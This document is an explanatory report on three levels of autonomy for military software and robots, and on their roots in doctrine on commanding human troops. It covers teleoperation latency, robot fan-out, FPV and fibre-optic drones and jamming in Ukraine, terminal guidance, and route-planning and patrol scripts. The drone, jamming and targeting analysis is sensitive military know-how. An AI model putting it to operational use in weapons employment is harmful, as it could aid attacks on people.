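# Command by directive, by plan and by intent: three ways of instructing military software

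## The three styles and the ideas about command behind them

Command by directive, command by plan and command by intent are three levels of autonomy for military software and machines, which differ in how much a human has to specify. The Communications-Electronics Research, Development and Engineering Center (CERDEC), the US Army's research organisation for command systems, described them in an article the Army published in 2017. Under command by directive, a human tells the machine or software what to do at every step. Under command by plan, humans specify the tasks, places and times, and the software works out details such as the path between points. Under command by intent, the software receives an objective and works out the tasks and the route itself.

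In the 1990s, American officers were already classifying ways of commanding people under very similar headings. They drew on a nineteenth-century German argument about how closely a general should control the officers below him. CERDEC wrote for readers who knew at least some of this background.

### Command, control and intent

The US Defense Department's dictionary defines command as the authority an officer holds to direct, coordinate and control forces, and command and control (C2) as the exercise of that authority over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. Zagurski (2005), in *Direct, Plan or Influence?*, presents these definitions alongside the Marine Corps' version, in which control means feedback about the effects of a commander's orders. Under the Marine Corps' definition, an officer who sends a unit off and hears nothing back has command of the unit but not control.

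An order normally includes the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose, its key tasks and the end state the commander wants. Subordinates need it when the plan stops fitting the situation. *Clarifying Command* (Friedman and Garard, 2020) illustrates this with the naval captain John Paul Jones, whom American commissioners authorised during the Revolution to distress the enemies of the United States in whatever manner he judged best. Jones chose the target, the approach and the method, and on 23 April 1778 he raided the English harbour of Whitehaven from small boats. When the candles his crew had brought to light the fires went out, no order covered the problem, but the crew went looking for another flame, found some tar and set fire to ships anyway.

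In mission command, a philosophy that generalises from cases like this one, superiors state the intent and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Friedman and Garard base it on the commander's intent and on the mission-type order, which tells a subordinate what to do but not how to do it. The US armed forces have been trying to make mission command their common practice since General Martin Dempsey's white paper of 2012. Dempsey argued that units that don't have to wait for instructions can act faster than an enemy whose units do.

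Marine Corps doctrine places mission command at one end of a spectrum and "detailed" command and control at the other. The chapter *Command and Control Theory* describes detailed control as an attempt to remove uncertainty by gathering information at the top and sending explicit orders down. This takes time and works badly when something interrupts the flow of reports and orders. Under mission command, the commander tries to need less certainty. The chapter acknowledges that no real commander sits at either extreme and that detailed control suits procedural or technical tasks, but it clearly favors an approach closer to mission command for the overall conduct of operations.

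CERDEC's staff use "mission command" for both the philosophy and a type of equipment, the "mission command systems" with which a commander and staff plan an operation, follow its progress and pass on orders. A mission command system can run under command by directive without contradiction, because the philosophy concerns how officers treat each other and the level concerns how much the user has to tell the program.

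### CERDEC's three levels

CERDEC wrote while the Pentagon was promoting a "third offset strategy", a plan to stay ahead of adversaries through technology. The first offset had relied on nuclear weapons in the 1950s and the second on stealth, precision-guided weapons and GPS in the 1970s and 1980s. The third was supposed to rely on people and machines working together. CERDEC had the narrower aim of speeding up the formal decision process that a commander's staff works through under time pressure in a fight. It hoped that software could save minutes or hours by doing the data-heavy, repetitive work and suggesting courses of action. Courses of action are candidate plans for the mission, which the staff compares before the commander chooses one.

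Much of the U.S. Army article therefore concerns software agents, which are programs that take in information, choose actions and carry them out for a user. CERDEC classes these as "autonomy at rest", since the program may run on a laptop in a headquarters and never move anything. "Autonomy in motion" covers platforms such as driverless vehicles and robots. Whether a system moves is separate from how a human instructs it, so in principle each of the three levels can apply to both kinds.

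CERDEC's example of command by directive is the bomb-disposal robot. One person drives one robot with a joystick over a radio link. The link has to carry a lot of data with very little delay, and the person can drive the robot only within the link's reliable range.

CERDEC puts planning software on the same level as a robot steered by joystick, because in both cases the user must tell the agent exactly what to do "through every step of the process". A logistics officer, for example, might use ordinary office software to estimate the fuel for a convoy. The officer picks the route, enters the distance, looks up and enters each vehicle's fuel consumption, and asks for the total. The program does the arithmetic quickly, but it takes no step until the officer calls for it. In 2017 CERDEC judged that most software and robotic systems worked this way.

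CERDEC had explored command by plan in its own research on reconnaissance missions. Operators identified an objective and told unmanned aircraft and ground vehicles to go to certain waypoints (positions on a map). The software then worked out how best to reach each one, for example by steering round obstacles. CERDEC made the modest claim that this was a first step from command by directive towards command by plan, and published no figures with it on how well the vehicles did.

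Two planning tools are also examples of the middle level. CERDEC was collecting users' opinions for a prototype that would guide a commander's staff through deciding which units go where and when, how much fuel, ammunition and water they will need, and when to refuel. A companion program, the Energy Aware Mission Planning Tool, would select supply routes, taking account of the vehicles on them and the weather, and calculate the fuel a course of action requires. Grouping these tools with the waypoint vehicles is slightly awkward, because the vehicles carry out a list of tasks that a human has already drawn up, while the tools help to draw up the list. In both cases, though, people have decided in advance which questions the software answers.

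At the highest level CERDEC describes, programmers "instruct the computer on how to figure out what to do" rather than tell it what to do. The system receives only an objective, such as patrolling and securing an area, without a list of waypoints or the other tasks involved.

The three levels have uneven support: command by directive has a robot that soldiers already used, while command by plan has a research programme and some unfinished tools. For command by intent, CERDEC offered a hypothetical order and named no system that could carry it out. The closest example in the U.S. Army article is a project with Carnegie Mellon University that ended in 2012 and concerned intent in the older, human sense. Researchers analysed the text and chat messages of a commander's staff to find key people, hidden connections and patterns of interest, so that the commander could see how well the staff was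 working together and communicate intent more effectively. The software helped people understand a commander but did not have to act on the commander's wishes itself. CERDEC also promised that commanders would keep the final decision on any course of action at every level.

### One patrol, ordered three ways

Suppose a company commander wants to secure the ground around a supply depot overnight and has one drone and two ground vehicles. Under command by directive, this takes three people, each controlling one machine and watching a video feed. Under command by plan, an operator might send the drone along the northern road at ten o'clock and the two vehicles to four waypoints on the southern side, and let the software steer them. Under command by intent, the commander names the area and asks for it to be kept secure until morning.

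The table breaks the mission into the decisions that a person or program has to make. The breakdown is this report's interpretation of the definitions, and CERDEC did not publish one like it.

| Decision | Command by directive | Command by plan | Command by intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Human | Human | Human |
| Division into tasks | Human | Human | Software |
| Assignment of vehicles | Human | Human | Software |
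| Order of the tasks | Human | Human | Software |
| Path | Human, by joystick | Software, between waypoints that a human chose | Software, including the choice of waypoints |
| Reaction to a surprise | Human | Software for an obstacle on the path; human for anything that changes the tasks | Software, unless a human steps in |
| Stopping | Human | Human, by fixing in advance where the task list ends | Software, by judging whether the area is secure, unless a human steps in |

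The rows down to the path follow fairly directly from what CERDEC wrote, but the last two involve more guesswork. CERDEC mentioned that the route software could handle obstacles, but did not discuss a vehicle that breaks down or a stranger at the fence. It also did not settle who declares the area secure. It wrote that the system needs no instructions on the tasks "required to pronounce an area secure", which could leave the pronouncement itself to a human. The table is based on the stronger reading, that the system makes the pronouncement, because a system given only an objective needs some way to tell whether it has reached it.

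Compared with command by directive, command by plan gives the software only partial control over two more things, the path and the reaction to a surprise. Command by intent gives it control over nearly everything else. On this mission, command by plan is therefore much closer to command by directive than to command by intent, although CERDEC described it as a "mid-level" of autonomy.

The word "human" is also ambiguous, because CERDEC's U.S. Army article gives the job of specifying to different people at each level. Under command by directive, it is a controller or a user. Under command by plan, "scientists" instruct the software on when, where and how to carry out tasks, though in the reconnaissance example a few sentences later "operators" choose the waypoints. Under command by intent, "developers" and "programmers" either do or do not tell the computer what to do.

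A programmer decides months or years ahead what the software will be able to do with an instruction, and an operator gives the instruction during the mission. Whether the programmer is counted can change how a system ranks. For example, a target drone might fly a fixed, preprogrammed circuit as soon as someone presses a button. The operator has almost nothing to do, so the drone is highly autonomous by CERDEC's opening criterion, the amount of human-to-machine interaction that a system needs. Yet its programmers specified every step, which is characteristic of the lowest level. The table avoids this problem by counting only the people who give orders during the mission, which is probably what most readers of the scheme have in mind.

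### Direction, plan and influence

The older scheme sorts ways of commanding human forces into command by direction, command by plan and command by influence. Thomas Czerwinski, who taught at the US National Defense University, named these three methods in "Command and Control at the Crossroads", published in the Army War College's journal *Parameters* (autumn 1996) and reprinted in his book *Coping with the Bounds* (Command and Control Research Program, 1998). The article condensed and extended the findings of the military historian Martin van Creveld, whose *Command in War* (1985) examined how commanders through history had coped with knowing too little.

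Direction, in which the commander watches the fighting and gives orders in person, is the oldest of the three styles. Distance limited how much of an army one person could direct. An ancient or medieval general could stay with one part of the army the whole time, or ride from unit to unit and direct each for a while. Directing everyone all the time remained what Czerwinski calls "the commander's dream", and armies largely gave up the method after the middle of the eighteenth century.

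Czerwinski thought that computers were about to revive command by directive. The Army was then planning a "digitized battlefield" on which a single reinforced brigade would carry more than 1,200 computers. Zagurski quotes Colonel Rick Lynch, who commanded one of the first brigades with such equipment. Lynch could see the position of every vehicle he had, and could have bypassed three layers of officers to tell a single tank crew where to go. He chose not to, but warned that other commanders would. Van Creveld had already described something similar in Vietnam. A company commander in a firefight might have his battalion commander circling above him in a helicopter, the brigade commander about a thousand feet above that, and the division commander higher still, all radioing him to ask what was happening.

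Czerwinski traces command by plan to Frederick the Great of Prussia, who tried to work out every move in advance and relied on drilled, strictly disciplined troops to carry them out. A plan can direct every unit at once, which a general on horseback could not. But it is rigid, because its author had to guess what would happen. Even so, command by plan became the norm for modern armies. Czerwinski objects that planners end up fighting the disorder of war as well as the enemy.

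Under command by influence, the commander sets only the outline and the minimum goals, and trusts subordinates to decide how to achieve them. Czerwinski identified it with the German practice of *Auftragstaktik*, usually translated as "mission-type orders" or "mission tactics", from which mission command also comes. *Auftragstaktik, or Directive Control, in Joint and Combined Operations* (Keithly and Ferris, 1999) dates the practice to the reforms that Prussia began in 1808 after Napoleon had crushed its army. The paper also quotes a text of 1806 that already advised commanders to give divisional generals the general idea in a few words and let them decide how to deploy.

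Samuels (2012), in *Understanding Command Approaches*, dates the explicit argument to the late nineteenth century, when German officers debated how to control troops who now had to spread out. Greater firepower had made dense formations suicidal, and a junior officer in a dispersed one often could not reach his superior to ask what to do. One camp favoured *Auftragstaktik*, arguing that the man on the spot knew the local situation better. The other favoured *Befehlstaktik*, detailed orders that subordinates followed rigidly, arguing that the senior commander knew the wider context. Both camps had a point, and neither kind of knowledge can replace the other.

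Czerwinski distinguishes the three methods by how they handle uncertainty. A directing commander prioritises it by going where ignorance would do the most harm. A planning commander centralises it and tries to settle as much as possible at headquarters beforehand. An influencing commander distributes it, so that each subordinate deals with the part he can see. Czerwinski pictures all three facing rapids. The first picks a way through and carries the boat where he must, the second builds a dam to raise the water above the rocks, and the third reads the current and uses it, as a kayaker does.

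He plainly preferred the kayaker, but he conceded that units acting on their own initiative are more likely to fire on each other by mistake, whereas a headquarters that knows where everyone is can prevent it. Friedman and Garard add that subordinates may fail to live up to the trust placed in them. They also doubt that the methods come in pure form. Jones had an order that left nearly everything to him, yet he planned his raids in advance, and when he went to seize a local nobleman he took command of the boat and piloted it up a narrow channel himself. Czerwinski had also written that commanders often combine the methods.

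Samuels thinks that two or three categories are too few. He asks whether commanders act as if they know more than their subordinates, whether subordinates use their initiative, and whether commanders step in when things go wrong. The yes-or-no answers combine to give eight approaches. One of them, which he calls "umpiring", looks much like mission command until something fails. The commander leaves subordinates free, sees that they are not going to achieve the intent, and still does nothing, as Sir Ian Hamilton did when the first landings at Gallipoli went astray in 1915. CERDEC's levels do not cover whether commanders step in. They rank systems by how much a human has to specify at the outset. Two systems on the same level could differ entirely in whether anyone watches and steps in afterwards, which is why the last two rows of the table needed an "unless".

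### Who coined the labels

Later writers usually credit van Creveld with the three styles. Zagurski wrote that van Creveld "describes three methods of command", and Friedman and Garard wrote that he identified three "genres". Czerwinski, who was closer to the source, was more careful, saying that he was elaborating on methods van Creveld had developed, "with extensions to both definitions and framework". He wrote in an endnote that much of his account was based on chapters 2 to 5 of van Creveld's book. He gave page numbers where he quoted van Creveld's sentences, but not for the three labels.

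Van Creveld also described two responses rather than three, at least in one passage. The Marine chapter *Command and Control Theory* opens with his remark that an organisation short of information can react in only two ways: process more information, or redesign itself and its task so as to need less. Czerwinski had three "iron rules" and paired each with a method: direction with greater processing capacity, plan with a drastically simpler organisation, and influence with dividing the task among units that can each handle a part semi-independently. The second and third rules are two versions of van Creveld's second reaction. So the historical material and the diagnosis are van Creveld's, and a good part of the threefold arrangement looks like Czerwinski's. It remains uncertain which of them first wrote "command by influence", so it seems safer not to attribute the labels to van Creveld.

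Military writers use the word "directive" in opposite senses. Keithly and Ferris call *Auftragstaktik* "directive control", meaning general guidance with the method left open. Samuels reports that his research group at Manchester once used "directive command" in the same sense. The term then fell out of use because people associated directives with prescriptive written orders, an association he calls strictly incorrect. The Marine Corps chapter, by contrast, lists the "detailed directive" among the tools of tight control. CERDEC's "command by directive" matches the Marine usage, so it means roughly the opposite of "directive control" in the literature on *Auftragstaktik*.

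### The machine commander, and CERDEC's debt to the triad

Lieutenant Colonel William McClure, an Air Force engineer, connected the three styles with thinking machines seventeen years before CERDEC's article. His *Technology and Command* (2000) described the history of human command as a move from direction to plan to influence. He then called the last of these "command-by-intent" and used the term for human forces throughout. He wrote that modern American commanders preferred this method, and that it worked when resources were plentiful, speed mattered and the failure of a single unit did not endanger the whole strategy.

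McClure expected those conditions to disappear. The US military was shrinking after the Cold War while keeping its worldwide commitments. A smaller force has less to spare for exploiting an opening and less room to recover from a local disaster, so its commanders would want to control operations themselves, and new sensors and networks would let them. He therefore predicted a return to command by direction. But they would be directing forces spread over a vast area, and the pace of operations and volume of information would be more than any human brain could manage. Commanders would turn to technology for help, which McClure thought might eventually lead to a "machine commander", a system that makes military decisions and executes them without waiting for a person.

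McClure cited the Energy Department's supercomputers for simulating nuclear weapons, which could then perform up to 3.88 trillion calculations a second. One of them filled 8,000 square feet and cost $94 million. He expected miniaturisation, or a link to a distant machine, to solve that problem. The machine's "mind" would come from software such as the combat simulations that the services were building for training and procurement. McClure did not claim that a machine commander was desirable in every respect. He noted that US doctrine was inconsistent about whether one was permissible, and he wanted military leaders to think the matter through before industry offered them one.

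McClure's machine sits at the top and gives detailed orders because humans have become too slow to do so, whereas the machines in CERDEC's article sit at the bottom and receive orders, which CERDEC hoped could become less detailed. McClure feared that technology would draw commanders away from command by intent, while CERDEC hoped it would let them extend command by intent to software. The two predictions are compatible, since a network that lets a headquarters steer every tank can also carry a one-line objective to a drone.

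It is an inference that CERDEC's scheme descends from the older triad, since the U.S. Army article cites no source for its labels and doesn't mention van Creveld, Czerwinski or McClure. But the resemblance is hard to attribute to chance. "Command by plan" is identical in both schemes, "directive" is close to "direction", the three styles come in the same order, and McClure had already replaced Czerwinski's "influence" with "intent". CERDEC's staff worked on command systems for an army in which this vocabulary was common, so they could easily have absorbed it without reading any of the three writers.

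If they did borrow it, they left out what the subordinate brings to the order, which command by influence depends on. Keithly and Ferris list mutual trust among its conditions, along with subordinates who report back and propose changes. They explain that people who trust each other come to anticipate each other's actions, so detailed instructions become unnecessary. An officer told to secure a depot has years of training and some acquaintance with the person giving the order, whereas CERDEC's patrol software would have only the objective and whatever its programmers had thought to give it.

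## Command by directive: a human specifies every step

Under command by directive, the person steering a machine is part of its control loop. A bomb-disposal robot films the ground ahead, compresses the video and sends it to a soldier's screen. The soldier sees a kerb, decides to go left and pushes the joystick. The robot receives the command and turns, and its camera shows the kerb from a new angle, so the soldier can see whether to push further. This cycle repeats for as long as the robot moves. If the soldier looks away, the robot has no other source of instructions and can only stop or carry on with the last command it received.

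### What the loop needs from the link

Nearly all the bandwidth in remote driving is used to show the driver the vehicle's surroundings. Varga and Haidegger estimate in *Teleoperation Bottlenecks* that the link from vehicle to driver needs 20 to 80 megabits per second, because the vehicle sends several video streams and laser scans at once. The driver's commands need very little by comparison. David Bruemmer of the software company 5D Robotics claimed in Mobility Engineering's *Making Unmanned Ground Vehicles Operate More Autonomously* that a simple three-dimensional drawing of a robot's surroundings takes 50,000 times less information than live video. He favoured such displays over video, so he had a reason to overstate the difference, but video would still take far more information even if the true ratio were much smaller.

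Delay matters because a remote driver steers by an old picture. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports an average of 202 milliseconds between an event in front of a test vehicle's camera and its appearance on the operator's screen. At 30 km/h, a vehicle travels about 1.7 metres in that time. The paper describes this delay as safe enough for driving below 20 km/h.

Camera-to-screen delay is only the first part of the loop. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) points out that measurements of it leave out the time between the operator's command and the vehicle's response. Suppose the camera-to-screen delay is 0.2 seconds, the driver takes 0.5 seconds to notice a pedestrian and brake, and the command and the brakes take another 0.1 seconds. In those 0.8 seconds, a vehicle moving at 30 km/h travels 6.7 metres before it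 begins to slow down. A drone flying at 100 km/h would cover 22 metres in the same time.

Longer delays also make steering unstable. A driver who sees the vehicle drifting right steers left, but the drift has already grown by then. By the time the video shows the vehicle back in the middle of the lane, it has crossed to the other side. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports an experiment on this effect with 30 lane-keeping runs at each of six settings. Without added delay, the video took about 62 milliseconds and the commands about 10. Slower video made the vehicle stray further from its lane. When the experimenters delayed the commands as well, the vehicle became less stable and more runs ended early. Performance declined nonlinearly, so a small increase can turn a seemingly harmless delay into a serious problem. A software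 controller did the steering, which isolated the effect of the delay, but a sensible person would probably have slowed down.

Varga and Haidegger think engineers now worry too much about networks. They argue that 5G can meet the needs of most remote operation under favourable conditions, and that the main limits are now the operator's skill, workload and grasp of the situation. In their experiment, five people used a surgical robot to guide a loop along a wire. Performance varied strongly with experience even though the round-trip delay was under 20 milliseconds. The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad claim. They also want remote drivers to receive video within 100 milliseconds, about half the delay that the 5G test vehicle achieved, although better video software could close some of that gap. Nor does their claim about favourable conditions cover operations in which an enemy is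 trying to break the link.

### Software that waits for the next instruction

The logistics officer works through a similar loop to estimate fuel, one operation at a time, but can leave the spreadsheet for an hour without it changing, whereas a vehicle left alone for a second may run off the road. The program therefore doesn't need a fast link, and the main drawback is how much of the officer's time it takes.

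That time adds up when a staff has to compare plans. Suppose a fuel estimate for one convoy route takes an officer ten minutes of looking up, typing and checking. Three courses of action with two possible routes each then take an hour. The computer spends perhaps a second of that hour calculating, so a faster one would barely help. If a bridge on two of the routes turns out to be down, the officer has to repeat the steps for their replacements.

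The same program can also be used at a higher level. When an officer writes a formula that recalculates every fuel total when a distance changes, the software takes over several steps. CERDEC's label is best understood as describing a way of using software, since most office programs can be used in more than one way.

### Why one person gets one machine

Researchers on human-robot interaction have a formula for how many robots one person can manage, a number they call fan-out. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give it in this form:

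fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long, on average, a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long the person must then spend with it to bring its performance back up. If a robot can run alone for 30 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to three other robots before returning to the first. The fan-out, or number of robots one person can operate, is therefore 30 ÷ 10 + 1 = 4.

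Now suppose that the robot is under joystick control and can run alone for only one second before it drifts off course. With the same 10 seconds of interaction, the fan-out is 1 ÷ 10 + 1, or 1.1, which rounds down to one robot. An operator can handle a second robot only when the neglect time is at least as long as the interaction time. Under joystick control it is much shorter, because the operator can hardly ever stop steering.

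The earlier *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich, expresses the same relation as a share of the operator's attention, calculated as interaction time divided by the sum of interaction time and neglect time. The joystick robot in the example takes 10 seconds out of every 11, or 91 per cent. Olsen and Goodrich also compare delay on the link to neglect. The effect on the robot is much the same whether the operator is looking elsewhere or the command is still on its way. A machine that cannot tolerate a second of neglect therefore cannot tolerate a second of delay, which is why it needs a fast link as well as an operator to itself.

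Crandall and colleagues tested the idea with 40 students who guided simulated robots through mazes. The students periodically had to neglect a robot for a set time while they did arithmetic or guided a second one. Joystick robots reached their best performance fastest once a student took over, but their performance fell to roughly zero after 30 seconds of neglect, while robots following a list of waypoints still worked at about 40 per cent of capacity. Students had to attend to a joystick robot almost constantly to maintain even a modest average performance. The joystick robots avoided obstacles by themselves, so a robot directed at every step would presumably have needed even more attention.

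The formula assumes that the robots are identical and independent, so that no robot can do another's job or affect how well another performs. It also assumes that the operator loses no time switching between them. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore treat it as an ideal upper bound. A robot may have to wait because another needs help at the same moment, or because the operator has not noticed that it is in trouble. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the interaction time. If the robots in the first example wait 20 seconds on average before getting their 10 seconds of attention, the fan-out falls from four to two. In their simulations of unmanned aircraft, including waiting time cut the predicted fan-out by up to 67 per cent.

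In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide the interaction time into choosing which robot to help, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution and entering the command. The first two take longer as the number of robots grows, so the interaction time is not fixed. In their experience, entering the command was a minor part of the total, so a better joystick would save little.

Their version of the formula also shows that the "plus one" counts the robot the operator is currently handling. This is reasonable for a car, which usually moves while somebody steers it. A factory robot stands idle while an engineer sets it up, so it should not be counted then. The "plus one" also means that the answer can never fall below one, even for a machine that needs several people to control it, as an unmanned aircraft still did when Cummings and Mitchell wrote.

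### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested the loop on a huge scale, mainly through first-person-view (FPV) drones. These are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers by the picture from an onboard camera, often straight into a target. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that by 2025 more than 500 Ukrainian companies were making 4.5 million of them a year. A pilot who steers throughout the flight can fly only one at a time, which is partly why drone warfare requires so many soldiers. Forces News reports a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia had 80,000 people in drone units and planned to have 165,000 by the end of the year, though many of them would not be pilots.

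A jammer floods the drone's radio frequencies with noise so that the receiver can't pick out the signal. It can block the commands going to the drone or the video coming back. Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, argues that interference with the commands has not disabled Ukraine's small-drone fleet, partly because the control radios hop between frequencies. He considers the video an acute weakness for both sides. This fits the bandwidth figures above, since a short command can get through a gap in the noise more easily than continuous video can. A pilot who loses the video may still be able to send commands but can't tell which ones to send.

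The use of fibre-optic drones is the clearest sign of how much damage jamming does. These drones unroll a thin glass cable as they fly, and radio jammers cannot affect them because commands and video travel along the cable as light. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that they now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The National Guard is only one branch, and the Kyiv Independent describes Ukraine as a whole as far less reliant on cable than Russia. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*, Russia turned to cable and jam-resistant radio networks because Ukrainian jamming had worked so well.

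Nobody seems to have a reliable count of these drones. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage* cites an estimate that the two countries together make around 50,000 a month. UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* repeats figures from the Financial Times, in which analysts at the Chinese investment bank Huatai Securities put demand for drone fibre at 146 million kilometres in 2026, 155 per cent more than the year before. That implies about 57 million kilometres in 2025. At 50,000 drones a month, each would have 95 kilometres of fibre, close to the longest range that anyone claims for them, so either the monthly count is too low or the fibre estimate is too high.

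UA.News reports that the price of good fibre has risen from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre, and quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer who says that the cable for a drone with a 30-kilometre range can cost almost $1,000. The Kyiv Independent reports that a radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. If the cable adds $1,000 to that, a fibre-optic drone costs nearly four times as much. On cost alone, it is worth buying only if it is nearly four times as likely to hit its target. For example, if half of the fibre-optic drones hit their targets, they are worth the extra money only if fewer than about 13 per cent of the radio drones do. This calculation ignores the pilot's time and the value of hitting a particular target quickly, both of which favour the cable. Some manufacturers have gone back to wireless control, using Starlink satellite terminals that cost about $300 each.

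Fibre-optic drones also affected the fighting in Russia's Kursk region, from which Ukrainian forces withdrew in March 2025. The Atlantic Council credits the drones with helping to make Ukraine's position there unsustainable, and reports that Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles than Russia. It is hard to say how much of that difference was due to the cable, because other weapons also destroyed vehicles, and the evidence that Russia concentrated its fibre-optic drones there comes from strike videos that Russian war bloggers chose to publish.

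The cable does not change the pilot's role. Each drone still has its own pilot, who can turn it away at the last second. But the drone can fly only as far as its spool of cable allows, and the cable can snag or break.

The other main response is terminal guidance, which is onboard guidance for the last part of the flight. The pilot flies the drone towards the target by radio and marks the target on the screen. Software then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the radio link fails. The link is usually weakest near the target, because a jammer mounted on a vehicle is strongest close to the vehicle, and a drone that dives towards the ground may drop out of sight of its pilot's antenna.

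Terminal guidance moves a small part of the mission from command by directive to command by plan, because the human chooses the target but the software works out the final path. If the link has gone and the truck turns out to be an ambulance, nobody can call the drone off, whereas a pilot connected by the cable still could. The software may also follow the wrong object when smoke or a tree hides the right one.

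In 2017, Stuart Young of the Army Research Laboratory predicted that communications against a capable enemy would be severely degraded and that soldiers would be too busy to steer robots. According to a U.S. Army article on his talk, his solution was robots that act on their own within the commander's intent. He was right about the communications, but in Ukraine one of the main solutions has been for operators to keep steering drones through long fiber-optic cables.

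### The case for steering every step

A human operator can use judgment at every step, including about things nobody anticipated. This suits bomb disposal well. The robot moves slowly and stays close to its operator, there is usually only one robot, and a wrong move can set off the bomb. Taking an extra second or two to think does little harm, and a programmer would struggle to list in advance every odd object a robot might find under a car.

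Constant control also lets people catch errors before they become serious. Olsen and Wood found this by accident when they measured how long simulated robots could run before getting stuck. They expected to use the result as the neglect time, but it was much too long. Videotapes showed that users regularly saw a robot heading into a dead end and redirected it before it arrived. The robot would have detected the problem only when it reached the obstacle. But users also gave the robots short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones, so some of their interventions may have been unnecessary. Similarly, if the officer with the fuel estimate looks at each figure before using it, he or she can notice a misplaced decimal point while it affects one vehicle and not yet the whole convoy.

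People also seem to value knowing what a machine will do. Mobility Engineering describes a series of experiments, some at the Idaho National Laboratory, in which people were more likely to use a poor robot they could predict than a better one they couldn't. A robot controlled entirely by joystick is about as predictable as a robot can be.

Command by directive depends on the operator having a good picture of what is happening. A video link is an imperfect substitute for the local knowledge that supporters of *Auftragstaktik* credited to the man on the spot. Bruemmer told Mobility Engineering about a robot in a radioactive environment that would not go through a door. On the video the door looked wide enough, so the operators repeatedly tried to steer the robot through by hand. If it had obeyed every command, it would have driven into the door frame. The operators stopped when they switched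 to a three-dimensional drawing of the walls, which showed that the robot would not fit.

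## Command by plan: a human sets the tasks and software fills in the route

Under command by plan, software does nearly all of the driving. To send a vehicle round a supply depot, an operator lists four waypoints in order, a time for reaching the first, a task at each one (such as filming the fence for two minutes), and a few limits, such as a top speed, a field to avoid and a battery level at which to return. The software works out how to travel between the waypoints, including how to get round a parked lorry.

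The operator can then look away until the vehicle reaches its next waypoint, which may take several minutes, so one operator can control more vehicles. The link can also be slow or patchy, because a list of waypoints contains so little data. But the operator has to think of everything important before the vehicle leaves.

### Finding a path on a grid

A route planner needs a map that assigns a number to every piece of ground. The example map has twelve squares, with a road running from west to east between a field and a marsh. A vehicle starts at the western end of the road and has to reach a waypoint at the eastern end. It can move north, south, east or west, and the number for each square is the time, in minutes, it takes to enter that square.

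| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (field) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| M (road) | start | 1 | 1 + threat | 1 (waypoint) |
| S (marsh) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An enemy on a nearby hill could see square M3, so the staff add a threat cost to it. They start with 2, which raises the square's total cost from 1 to 3.

The standard method is a shortest-path algorithm that the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. The program keeps a list of the squares it has found a route to and the lowest total cost so far for each. It takes the square with the lowest total, treats that total as final, and checks whether going through that square gives any of its neighbours a lower total. It repeats these steps with the remaining squares until the waypoint has the lowest total.

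From the start, the vehicle can reach M2 in 1 minute, N1 in 2 and S1 in 4. M2 has the lowest total, which is final because any other route there would begin with a square that already takes longer to reach, and further moves could only add time. Going through M2 gives totals of 3 minutes for N2, 4 for M3 and 5 for S2. The program checks N1 next but finds only a slower route to N2. Going through N2 gives a total of 5 for N3. Going through M3 gives a total of 5 for the waypoint, M4, and the program finds nothing faster through S1. It then reads the path backwards from M4 to M3 to M2, and the vehicle drives straight down the road.

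Now suppose someone reports movement on the hill and the staff raise the threat cost from 2 to 7. The road route then costs 10, while the field route through M2, N2, N3 and N4 costs 8, so the program sends the vehicle that way. The destination is the same, and nobody has drawn a new path. At a threat cost of 5, the two routes would tie.

A threat cost of 7 means that the staff would accept seven extra minutes of driving to stay out of M3. The algorithm cannot check whether that is sensible, and it weighs the threat against other costs. If N2 floods and its cost rises to 10, the field route costs 16, the marsh route 14 and the road route still 10, so the vehicle returns to the road past the hill. A commander who meant "never enter M3" should have forbidden the square, and the program would then have chosen the marsh.

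Army planners use more detailed maps but face the same problem of deciding how much weight to give each factor. A proposal from MIT Lincoln Laboratory describes operators plotting routes by hand and suggests an algorithm that would weigh distance, changes in elevation and "significant activities", the Army's term for incidents such as attacks. It would show several routes, because priorities vary by person and mission. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports on a winter planner that accounts for terrain, snowpack and vehicle type. Another tool, ENROUTE, uses pavement structure and the effects of climate to estimate whether a road can support a convoy, according to the U.S. Army's *Science and Technology Demonstration Highlights ERDC’s Accomplishments*.

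### Scripts, and events that match no branch

A path takes the vehicle from one waypoint to the next, but the vehicle also needs instructions for what to do when something happens on the way. Programmers often write these as a state machine. The program is always in one of a fixed number of states, and a list of rules determines what it does when an event occurs in each state. A short script for the depot patrol might look like this:

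| State | If this happens | Then do that |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | The way is blocked | Plan a new path |
| Driving | The vehicle reaches a waypoint | Film for two minutes, then head for the next |
| Driving | A person comes within 30 metres | Stop, send a picture and switch to Waiting |
| Driving | The battery falls below 25 per cent | Switch to Returning |
| Waiting | The operator sends "continue" | Switch to Driving |
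| Waiting | The operator sends "return" | Switch to Returning |
| Returning | The way is blocked | Plan a new path |
| Returning | The vehicle reaches the depot | Park and switch off |

Suppose the vehicle meets a stranger, sends the operator a picture and waits, but the operator is busy. After an hour the battery falls below 25 per cent. The script's low-battery rule applies only in the Driving state, so the vehicle keeps waiting until the battery is flat.

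The programmer could add the missing rule. In a larger script, though, a rule that should always apply has to appear in every state, and it is easy to forget one. A behaviour tree, a format that video game programmers made popular, avoids this by putting the rules in order of priority:

1. If the battery is below 25 per cent, return to the depot.
2. If a person is within 30 metres, stop, send a picture and wait for the operator.
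3. Otherwise, drive to the next waypoint and film there.

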